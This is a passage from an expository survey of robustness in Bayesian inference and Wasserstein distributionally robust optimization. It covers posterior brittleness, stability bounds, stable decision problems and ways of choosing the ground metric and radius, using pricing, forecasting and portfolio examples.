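If a = 1, the estimate cannot change, but the statistician learns nothing, because the data are equally probable under every distribution. With a = 2, the highest estimate is 0.8, and with a = 10 it is 0.99. If the limit instead applies to each of n draws separately, a² becomes a²ⁿ. Even a factor of 1.1 per draw then allows an estimate of 0.98 after twenty draws. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict, since evidence can change a belief only if the evidence is more probable in some states than in others.

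### Typical data instead of the worst data

*Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2016) avoids depending on a particular dataset by fixing the true parameter and drawing the data from it at random. It examines whether nearby priors usually lead to nearby posteriors once there are enough data. Inference is qualitatively robust if, for every tolerance ε and any small enough change to the prior, enough data will bring the posteriors within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − ε.

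Nearby priors can also lead to posteriors that converge to different limits. Under standard conditions, a posterior converges to the truth if the prior gives every relative-entropy neighbourhood of the truth positive probability, however small. If the probability near the truth is tiny, removing it changes the prior very little in total variation, but the posterior then converges somewhere else. In the coin example, if the true chance of heads is 0.9, the posterior from the second prior eventually settles on 0.9, while the posterior from the first stays at 0.5 however long the tosses continue.

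The evidence that separates the priors is now typical, because the coin really is biased. This does not refute the guarantee for a fixed plan. The second prior gives the biased coin a probability of only 0.01, so it gives whatever happens in that case the same small weight.

Spreading the prior over every possible parameter value doesn't always make the posterior robust. Owhadi and Scovel show that if the parameter can be any real number, every prior gives very little probability to some distant region. If the truth lies in that region, moving this probability elsewhere changes the posterior's limit. If the parameter lies between 0 and 1, robustness is possible, but the permitted error in the prior depends on the tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.005, the error must be less than 1/51 in total variation, because it takes 51 open intervals of radius 0.01 to cover the range. Owhadi and Scovel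 infer that the most robust prior spreads its probability as evenly as possible.

Misspecification creates a similar problem. If the true distribution lies outside the model, giving it a tiny prior probability can shift the posterior toward it, even when the original prior was smooth and covered the whole model.

Small changes in relative entropy do not have these effects if they are measured by R(ν‖μ), the divergence of the original prior ν with respect to the altered prior μ. If R(ν‖μ) is finite, someone who starts from μ can still learn whatever they could have learned from ν. A small R(μ‖ν) does not guarantee this. If ν is the second prior for the coin and μ puts all its probability on 0.5, R(μ‖ν) is only 0.01, but no evidence can move μ away from 0.5.

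These results also matter for computation, because forecasters often use an approximate posterior as the prior for the next round of data. Standard simulation methods approximate posteriors in total variation at best, so Owhadi and Scovel warn that small errors in one round may become large in the next.

### Bounds on the change in a posterior

Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves more reassuring results, which hold the evidence fixed and let the change in the prior shrink. Let L(θ) be the likelihood, scaled if necessary so that it never exceeds 1, and let Z be its average under the original prior. For coin tosses, Z is simply the probability of the observed result. In total variation,

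distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors.

A large change in the posterior thus requires either a large change in the prior or improbable evidence. When we average over all possible results, Z drops out of the bound, and the average total variation distance between the posteriors is at most twice the distance between the priors. This holds whichever of the two priors we use to weight the results.

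For the Wasserstein distance, Sprungk assumes that no two states are more than D apart and that the likelihood has a finite Lipschitz constant K. If Z′ is the average likelihood under the altered prior, then

distance between posteriors ≤ (1 + DK)² / min(Z, Z′)² × distance between priors.

The proof uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. It considers a function f with Lipschitz constant 1 that is 0 at some state, so its values lie between −D and D. The posterior average of f is the prior average of fL divided by Z. The product fL has Lipschitz constant at most 1 + DK, so its average changes by at most 1 + DK times the distance between the priors. Z changes by at most K times that distance. Dividing by a small Z magnifies both changes.

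When the original prior is a point mass, a sharper version of the theorem replaces the factor with (1 + DK)/Z′. After one head, the bound on the distance between the coin posteriors is 0.016, and the actual distance is 0.007. After twenty heads, the bound is 69, which is useless because two chances can't differ by more than 1.

The Lipschitz condition matters because, without it, nearby priors can lead to distant posteriors even when the evidence is likely under both. Suppose a seller believes that a buyer's valuation is equally likely to be 10 or 12, and the buyer accepts a price of 10. The seller learns nothing, since both types accept. If the seller's prior had instead put the lower valuation at 9.99, the seller would learn from the acceptance that the valuation is 12. The two priors are 0.005 apart and the posteriors are 1 apart, although the buyer accepts with probability at least one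 half under both priors. The likelihood of acceptance jumps from 0 to 1 at a valuation of 10, so no Lipschitz bound applies. Sprungk shows that if the likelihood is continuous, posteriors converge in Wasserstein distance whenever the priors do, though possibly slowly.

Sprungk also shows that sensitivity generally grows with the amount of data. Suppose the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, and the data point ever more clearly to 0.5. Moving all the prior probability between 0.49 and 0.51 to the upper end of that interval changes the prior by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.0002, but the posteriors end up 0.01 apart, 50 times as far. This ratio grows without limit as the interval narrows around 0.5. The posteriors still remain close in Wasserstein distance, whereas their total variation distance reaches its maximum.

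### Errors in the data

Latz keeps the prior and the model fixed and studies how the posterior responds to small changes in the data. The posterior varies continuously with the data, both in total variation and in the weak topology, if the likelihood is positive, continuous in the data and bounded by a function with a finite average under the prior. It also varies continuously in the Wasserstein distance of order p if that bound is a constant and the prior has a finite p-th moment. These conditions cover any measurement with ordinary Gaussian noise, even if the link from the state to the data is a black-box computer program.

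Continuity doesn't limit how fast the posterior changes. In one of Latz's examples, the observation is the cube of the sum of the state and the noise. The posterior changes continuously with the observation, but its rate of change grows without bound as the observation approaches 0.

If someone measures a valuation without noise, the posterior is a point mass at the measured value. This posterior varies continuously with the measurement in Wasserstein distance but not in total variation.

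### Why both sets of theorems are true

Brittleness does not conflict with Latz's theorems, because they assume a fixed prior and model. It does appear to conflict with Sprungk's bounds, for two reasons.

The two results take their steps in a different order. Sprungk fixes the evidence, and therefore Z, then lets the error in the prior shrink. Owhadi and colleagues fix the size of the error, then make the observation more precise, which drives Z towards zero. As Z shrinks, the bound becomes useless before the posterior breaks down.

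The two also measure errors in the model differently. Owhadi and colleagues call two models close if, for each θ, they give similar probabilities to all sets of possible data. The likelihood of the observed data can still change enormously between such models. Sprungk calls two models close if their log-likelihoods at the observed data are similar on average over θ. The models in the example with the gap are very close in the first sense but far apart in the second, because the log-likelihood of the observed draw changes by about 21 for 99.9% of the values of θ.

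The theorem about moments concerns the set of all priors with a few fixed moments. Sprungk's bounds do not cover this set because it is not a small ball around one prior.

A statistician who can say, to within a small factor, how probable the observed data are under each parameter value can rely on Sprungk's bounds. Someone who knows only that the model is roughly right as a description of all possible data cannot rely on them, especially if the measurements are very precise. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that coarser models may be safer in that case.

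### Stable decision problems

A decision-maker may care less about the posterior than about how good the resulting decision is. In 1978, Joseph Kadane and David Chuang called a decision problem stable if decisions that are nearly optimal under a slightly wrong prior are also nearly optimal under the right one. Kadane and C. Srinivasan later developed this theory.

Stanca recounts Kadane and Chuang's example of an unstable problem. A forecaster wants to minimise the expected squared error, so the best forecast is the mean. Suppose the forecaster is certain that the state is 10, and then moves probability 1/n to a state of n². As n grows, the new priors converge to the original in the weak topology, but the best forecast rises to 109.9 at n = 100 and about 1,010 at n = 1,000. The priors do not converge in the uncapped Wasserstein distance, which is 99.9 at n = 100, the same as the change in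 the forecast. The best forecast can never move by more than the uncapped Wasserstein distance between the priors.

In Stanca's theory, a decision problem is robust if its value, the highest expected utility the person can achieve, changes continuously with the prior in the weak topology. It is strongly robust if nearly optimal choices under the altered priors also converge to an optimal choice under the original. Stanca assumes that each available option gives bounded outcomes that vary continuously with the state. The problem is then robust if the set of options is compact, and strongly robust if there is also only one best option. The seller who is indifferent between prices of 10 and 6 illustrates why uniqueness matters, although posted prices do not meet the continuity condition.

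One of Stanca's examples is an investor with logarithmic utility who divides money between two assets. For each dollar invested, the risky asset returns between 0 and 1 dollar, with all values equally likely, and the safe asset returns 1/3 of a dollar. The optimal share in the risky asset is 71.6%. If the investor assigns a 1% probability to the risky asset returning 1 dollar for certain, the optimal share rises only to about 72.6%.

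An analyst who wants to test for robustness can't easily change what the investor believes, so Stanca changes the assets instead. Suppose the risky asset returned exactly 1 whenever its return would otherwise have been above some high threshold. For each share, some threshold gives the investor the same expected utility as the altered belief would, so the analyst can observe choices among altered assets. Stanca proves that a problem is robust exactly when some nearly optimal choices in these altered problems approach an optimal choice in the original one.

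Stanca also calculates how fast the value of a robust problem changes when the person mixes a little of another prior Q into the original prior P. If x* is the only best option under P, the rate is

E_Q[u(x*)] − E_P[u(x*)].

The value of x* itself changes at this rate, so choosing again brings no first-order benefit. In the investor's case, adjusting the share to 72.6% is worth about 0.004% of wealth.

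The formula covers small mixtures, such as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a zero valuation, but not small shifts in the state. Stanca's robustness allows the person to choose again after the prior changes. It therefore suits someone who will learn the correct prior before acting, while a robust guarantee is for someone who has to commit to a decision before learning it.

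## How should the ground metric and the radius be chosen?

Neighbourhoods in a weak, convex metric give robust guarantees for every positive radius, whatever ground metric defines the distance between states, so the decision-maker has to choose both. The ground metric determines which errors in the state count as equally large, and the radius determines how much error to allow for. Either choice can change the best decision.

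### Absolute and relative errors

The distance between two positive valuations can be absolute, |x − y|, or logarithmic, |ln x − ln y|. The same sequences of positive valuations converge under both, so they give the same weak topology on priors. But a fall from 100 to 90 dollars is ten times the size of a fall from 10 to 9 dollars under the absolute distance, and the same size under the logarithmic distance.

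Suppose a seller believes that 88% of buyers value an item at 10 dollars and 12% at 100 dollars. A seller who is certain of this prior would charge 100 and earn 12 on average, rather than charge 10 and earn 10. Around a valuation of 10, an absolute radius of 0.1 dollars and a logarithmic radius of 0.01 both allow an average error of about 10 cents.

| Ground metric | Best price below 10 | Its guarantee | Best price between 10 and 100 | Its guarantee |
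|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, radius 0.1 | 9.00 | 8.10 | 90.87 | 9.91 |
| Logarithmic, radius 0.01 | 9.00 | 8.15 | 71.65 | 6.45 |

The seller charges about 91 dollars under the absolute distance and 9 under the logarithmic distance. At a price of 90.87, Nature has to lower a rich buyer's valuation by more than 9 dollars to prevent a sale. It can do this to only 1.1% of all buyers under the absolute distance, but to 10.4% under the logarithmic distance, which is most of the rich buyers, and the guarantee at that price falls to 1.41.

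The absolute distance suits a seller who thinks an error of a dollar is about as plausible at 100 as at 10, for example because they are unsure of a delivery charge that every buyer pays. The logarithmic distance suits errors that grow in proportion to the valuation, such as a wrong exchange rate. However, it puts a valuation of 0 infinitely far from every positive valuation, so no radius allows for a buyer who does not want the item. The distance between ln(1 + x) and ln(1 + y) is finite at 0. It is close to the absolute distance for valuations of a few cents and to the logarithmic distance for large ones.

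A cap on the ground metric limits how much of the radius a large error uses up. Without a cap, an error twice as large uses up twice as much, but with a cap of 50 cents, a misplaced decimal point uses up no more than an error of 50 cents. For the seller who is certain of 10 and chooses a radius of 0.1, this cap raises the best fixed price from 9 to 9.50 dollars and lowers the guarantee from 8.10 to 7.60. Nature can now move a fifth of the probability to any valuation, so a discount of more than 50 cents gives no extra protection.

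### States with several components

If a state has several components, the ground metric can be a weighted sum of the changes in each. A natural weight is the reciprocal of a plausible error in that component. If a seller trusts estimates of delivery costs to within 10 cents and of the valuation to within a dollar, weights of 10 and 1 make these two errors equally large.

An infinite weight rules out any change in a component. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, describe a well-known case from regression, which predicts an outcome y from variables x with coefficients a. Nature may change x but not y, and the order-2 distance has radius δ. The worst average squared error is then

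(root mean squared error + δ|a|)²,

where the size |a| of the coefficients depends on how one measures changes in x. With the ordinary Euclidean distance, |a| is the Euclidean length, and the problem is closely related to ridge regression. If only the largest change in any component of x counts, |a| is the sum of the absolute coefficients, which gives the square-root LASSO. A statistician who picks one of these standard methods has thus implicitly picked a ground metric.

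If the ground metric forbids changes in y, two slightly different outcomes are infinitely far apart, so the metric no longer induces the usual topology. This is not a problem for squared error, which changes smoothly with y, but a payoff that jumps in y could drop sharply just outside the neighbourhood.

### A radius from past data

When the reference prior is the empirical distribution of N independent observations, one can ask how far it is likely to be from the true distribution. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the expected order-1 distance by a constant times

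- N^(−1/2) for states on a line,
- N^(−1/2) ln(1 + N) in two dimensions,
- N^(−1/d) in d dimensions, if d is at least 3.

These rates require that extreme states are not too likely. A finite moment of some order above 2 is enough in every dimension. The table gives the rates without their constants.

| Observations | 1 dimension | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
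| 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Halving the Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution and the true one takes four times as many observations on a line and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. If we divide a ten-dimensional cube into N equal small cubes and draw N points uniformly from it, many of the small cubes will contain no point. Much of the probability in an empty cube then has to travel a distance comparable to the small cube's side, which is proportional to N^(−1/10).

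How fast the empirical distribution converges depends on how the true distribution fills the space. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) finds a rate of exactly N^(−1/d) for a d-dimensional distribution. A distribution on two points has the rate N^(−1/2) in any space, because the only error is in the two frequencies. If half of all buyers value an item at $0 and half at $10, the frequency in a sample of 100 is wrong by about 4 percentage points on average, and the Wasserstein distance is about 40 cents.

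A decision-maker usually wants the ball to be large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. For distributions with light enough tails, Fournier and Guillin bound the probability that the empirical distribution of N samples is more than x from the true one. For x up to 1, the bound is C exp(−cNx²) on a line and C exp(−cNx^d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions. Setting it to, say, 5% and solving for x gives the radius. If the true distribution lies in the ball, the worst-case expected loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss, which was Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's original argument for the method.

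The constants C and c depend on features of the unknown distribution, and they are hard to pin down. *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2021) makes them explicit for bounded data. In three or more dimensions, if each component varies by at most L and the permitted probability of failure is β, the order-1 radius is

L [ C* N^(−1/d) + √(2d ln(1/β)/N) ],

where C* is a known constant. The first term bounds the expected distance, and the second allows for an unlucky sample. With d = 10, N = 10,000, β = 0.05 and L = 1, the second term is 0.08 and the first is 0.40 times C*. Almost all the trouble with high dimensions therefore comes from the first term, and accepting more risk of failure hardly helps.

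### Protecting the decision instead of covering the truth

A ball that contains the true distribution gives a guarantee for every payoff at once, including payoffs irrelevant to the decision. The Wasserstein distance is the largest error in the average of any function with Lipschitz constant 1, and the number of very different functions of this kind grows quickly with the dimension. A single decision depends on only one average, whose sampling error is of order 1/√N in any dimension.

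Jose Blanchet and several co-authors turned this observation into a rule, which *Robust Wasserstein Optimization and its Application in Mean-CVaR* (2023) describes. The radius is the smallest for which, at a chosen confidence level, the ball contains at least one distribution, not necessarily the true one, that makes the decision that is best under the true distribution optimal.

Suppose a forecaster wants to minimise expected squared error, so the best forecast is the true mean. The nearest distribution with that mean is the sample shifted by the difference between the true mean and the sample mean. The radius is therefore the half-width of a confidence interval for the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 and 400 observations, the 95% radius is 1.96 × 2/20, or about 0.20.

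Blanchet's result holds as the sample size goes to infinity with the dimension fixed. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) notes that people often want robust methods because they have few data and many variables, and develops guarantees for finite samples. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) also obtains finite-sample results that avoid the slow rate, using a different approach.

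Another reason to consider a radius of order 1/√N comes from Bartl and colleagues, who show that, in smooth problems, a radius of exactly 1/√N shifts the chosen decision by an amount comparable to the sampling noise. In large samples, a radius that shrinks much faster would have no noticeable effect, and one that shrinks much more slowly would outweigh the information the data give about the decision.

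Extra structure can also improve the rate. If the components of the state are independent, each can be estimated separately, at the rate for its own dimension. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) first combines the separate balls into a "hyperrectangle" of product distributions, which is not convex. It then constructs a convex set by setting a separate transport budget for each component. Mixing any prior with the centre reduces its use of every budget in the same proportion, so the earlier proof of richness also applies to the convex set.

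Many analysts choose the radius by cross-validation. They solve the problem on part of the data with several radii and keep the radius that performs best on the rest. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) recommends such adaptive methods because a radius from a general theorem is safe but does not account for how difficult the actual data set is. The test data, however, come from the same source as the training data, so cross-validation cannot show how much allowance to make for future data that differ from both.

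### A radius from judgement

When the reference prior is someone's opinion, there is no sample from which to calculate the radius. But the Wasserstein distance has the same units as the state, so we can ask that person about the radius fairly directly. If a seller is certain of one valuation, the radius is the largest average error the seller wants to allow for. A seller whose past estimates were off by 40 cents on average could start with a radius of $0.40. With a more complicated prior, the seller can describe a few rival priors that seem barely believable, calculate their distances from the reference prior, and use the largest. With relative entropy, the seller would have to give an average log-likelihood ratio, which few sellers could do.

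It also helps to see which radii would make a difference. The table gives the guarantees, in dollars, of three fixed prices for the seller who believes the valuation is 10.

| Radius | Price 9.90 | Price 9.00 | Price 8.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.91 | 8.91 | 7.96 |
| 0.05 | 4.95 | 8.55 | 7.80 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 8.10 | 7.60 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 5.40 | 6.40 |

Among these prices, 9 is best for every radius between 0.01 and 0.2, so a seller who is sure that the average error is between 1 and 20 cents doesn't need to know the radius more precisely. Guarantees change continuously with the radius when it is positive, so a small mistake in the radius does little harm, although near zero they can change very fast.

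Bartl and colleagues propose starting from a safety target and reporting the largest radius at which a system still meets it. At a price of 9 dollars, expected revenue is sure to be at least 8 dollars up to a radius of 0.11, and at least 5 dollars up to 0.44. The seller can then judge whether errors of that size are believable.

A very large radius makes the reference prior irrelevant. Carassus and Wiesel study an investor who must hold at least a given total in risky assets. As the radius grows without limit, the investor's best portfolio approaches an equal split among those assets, whatever the reference prior. If the recommended portfolio hardly changes with the data, the radius may be too large.

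### First-order sensitivity

For small radii, Bartl and colleagues give a formula that does not require solving the worst-case problem. Let f be the loss from the best decision under the reference prior μ, and assume that f is smooth, that it does not grow too fast, and that this decision is unique. For a Wasserstein distance of order p above 1 and a small radius δ, the lowest achievable worst-case loss is approximately

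E_μ[f] + δ (E_μ[|∇f|^q])^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Nature shifts each state x by a small amount Z, which raises the loss f by about ∇f(x)·Z. The radius limits the average p-th power of |Z|. By Hölder's inequality, Nature raises the expected loss most by moving every state in the direction of steepest increase, and farther where the slope is greater. When p = 2, the worst-case expected loss therefore rises, per unit of radius, by about the root mean square slope.

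Suppose a forecaster wants to minimise squared error and predicts the mean of a quantity with standard deviation 3. The expected loss is 9, and the root mean square slope of the loss is 2 × 3 = 6. With an order-2 radius of 0.1, the formula gives 9.60, while the exact worst case is (3 + 0.1)² = 9.61. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) derives the second-order term, which accounts for the 0.01 difference here, and gives a method for deriving higher-order terms.

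Bartl and colleagues also find that adjusting the decision to the radius brings no first-order benefit. If the problem is smooth and the radius is small, one can keep the original decision and report the sensitivity alongside it.

Neither conclusion applies to posted prices, because revenue jumps when the valuation reaches the price. If valuations are uniform between 9 and 11 and the price is 9, the order-1 guarantee is 9(1 − √r) for small r. Its slope at zero is infinite, so no linear approximation exists. For the seller who is certain that the valuation is 10, keeping the original price gives a worst-case revenue of zero at every positive radius.

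### Are these neighbourhoods too cautious?

At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case priors put a tenth of the probability just below the seller's price, whether that price is 9 or 8.50. No seller believes that buyers cluster just below whatever price the seller chooses, so one might conclude that the guarantee is needlessly low.

But the point mass has little effect. If Nature has to spread the displaced buyers evenly between 8.90 and 9, it can move 9.5% of all buyers instead of 10%, and the guarantee rises only from 8.10 to 8.14. Requiring a narrower spread makes even less difference. The guarantee is low mainly because one buyer in ten is allowed to value the item at about a dollar less, which is not obviously absurd.

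The objection is stronger when losses are unbounded, as in the insurance example, because remote point masses then matter too. For a seller with bounded revenue, the radius keeps the probability of these masses too small to do much harm.

A decision-maker who knows more can restrict the neighbourhood further. Suppose the seller is sure that the mean valuation is 10. Nature must then offset every fall in valuations with an equal rise elsewhere, which doubles the transport needed to prevent a sale. The best fixed price rises from $9 to $9.29, and the guarantee from $8.10 to $8.64. This restriction does not endanger robustness. The resulting set fixes the average valuation and limits the average distance from 10. Both are averages of continuous functions, so the set is rich by Ball and Kattwinkel's theorem on moment sets.

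Knowing the mean can help much less in other problems. Bartl and colleagues price an option to buy a share in a year at 20% above today's price, assuming the standard Black–Scholes model with a volatility of 20%. For a share worth 1 dollar, the option is worth about 2.1 cents. Under the first-order formula, the highest possible value within an order-2 radius of 0.01 is 0.39 cents more. Pricing theory requires the mean future price to equal today's, but imposing this reduces the increase only slightly, to 0.36 cents.

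Ruling out states is riskier. Suppose the seller keeps the radius of 0.1 but also assumes that no buyer values the item at less than 9. The item then always sells at a price of 9, so the guarantee at that price rises from 8.10 to 9. But the set contains a prior with a tenth of the buyers at exactly 9. If those buyers actually value the item at 8.99, revenue falls to 8.10, which is the guarantee without the restriction.

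As before, the remedy is to take a neighbourhood of the restricted set. If the seller allows for a further average error of a tenth of a cent, the best fixed price is about 8.91, with a robust guarantee of 8.81. The seller keeps most of the benefit of knowing the lower limit without having to know it exactly.

### Neighbourhoods built from a posterior

Someone with both a statistical model and data can build the ambiguity set from a posterior over the model's parameters. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) propose two such sets in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*. The first contains the distributions within a given relative entropy of the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the model's predictions over the posterior. The second contains the distributions whose relative entropy from the model, averaged over the posterior, is within a given limit. For many standard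 models, the second set is also a relative-entropy ball, but with a different centre and a smaller radius.

They tested these sets on a shop that has only 20 past observations and pays 3 per unsold unit and 8 per unit of unmet demand. They compared the sets with an earlier method that finds a worst case for each parameter value and then averages. Over 500 simulated data sets with normally distributed demand for five products, both new sets gave a better trade-off between the mean and variance of costs. With exponential demand, the advantage disappeared when 900 simulated draws were used instead of 25 or 100. In a portfolio problem with 28 Dow Jones stocks, the second set performed about as well as the earlier method but took about a hundredth of a second to solve instead of several seconds.

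Both sets share relative entropy's weakness of excluding any state that the centre rules out, and both depend on a posterior that outliers can distort. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) therefore uses a kernel distance and a posterior designed to resist outliers. In its illustration, a fifth of the data are outliers. The relative entropy from the ordinary predictive distribution is 0.38 for the true distribution but only 0.18 for a distribution whose mean is far too high, so any relative-entropy ball that includes the true distribution also includes the other one. With the new centre and the kernel distance, the true distribution is closer, at 0.55 against 0.65 for the other.

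With 10% or 20% of the shop's training data contaminated, the new set gave the best trade-off between mean and variance. With clean data and a correct model, the relative-entropy sets did better. A kernel ball around the raw data also did slightly better than the new set in one test, where demand for five products had two peaks and the model allowed for only one. The new set's extra protection is therefore worth having mainly when the data may be contaminated, and it takes more computing time. With a Gaussian kernel, which gives a weak, convex metric, the new set also provides global robustness.

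The radius for this set has two parts. The first shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension, where n is the number of observations. The second is the distance from the true distribution to the closest distribution in the model, which more data does not reduce.

### Doubts that more data cannot remove

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish posterior sensitivity from likelihood sensitivity. Posterior sensitivity measures how fast the worst expected cost rises when the weights on the parameter values may be wrong. Likelihood sensitivity measures the same for the distribution of outcomes given the parameters. For relative entropy and similar divergences, posterior sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the expected cost across parameter values, and likelihood sensitivity is proportional to the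 average standard deviation of the cost when the parameters are known.

In their pricing example, expected demand is a + bp at price p, and actual demand varies around it with a standard deviation of 3. The seller estimates a at 5, with a standard deviation of 0.75, and b at −0.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Ignoring robustness, the best price is 5 dollars, which earns 12.50 dollars on average. By their formulas, lowering the price to 4 dollars costs 50 cents of expected revenue but reduces likelihood sensitivity by a fifth and posterior sensitivity by more than a third.

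As data accumulate, the seller learns a and b, and posterior sensitivity falls to zero. Likelihood sensitivity remains because the seller may still be wrong about how demand varies around its mean.

The same distinction applies to a Wasserstein radius. If past sales come from a market within distance j of the future one, the triangle inequality implies that the distance from the data to the future distribution is at most j plus the sampling error. Suppose buyers again value an item at 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the seller thinks tastes may have shifted by 10 cents on average. With 100 past sales, the typical sampling error is 40 cents, so a radius of about 50 cents is reasonable. With 10,000 sales, the sampling error is 4 cents and the radius can fall to about 14 cents, but it should not fall below 10 cents however many sales the seller records.
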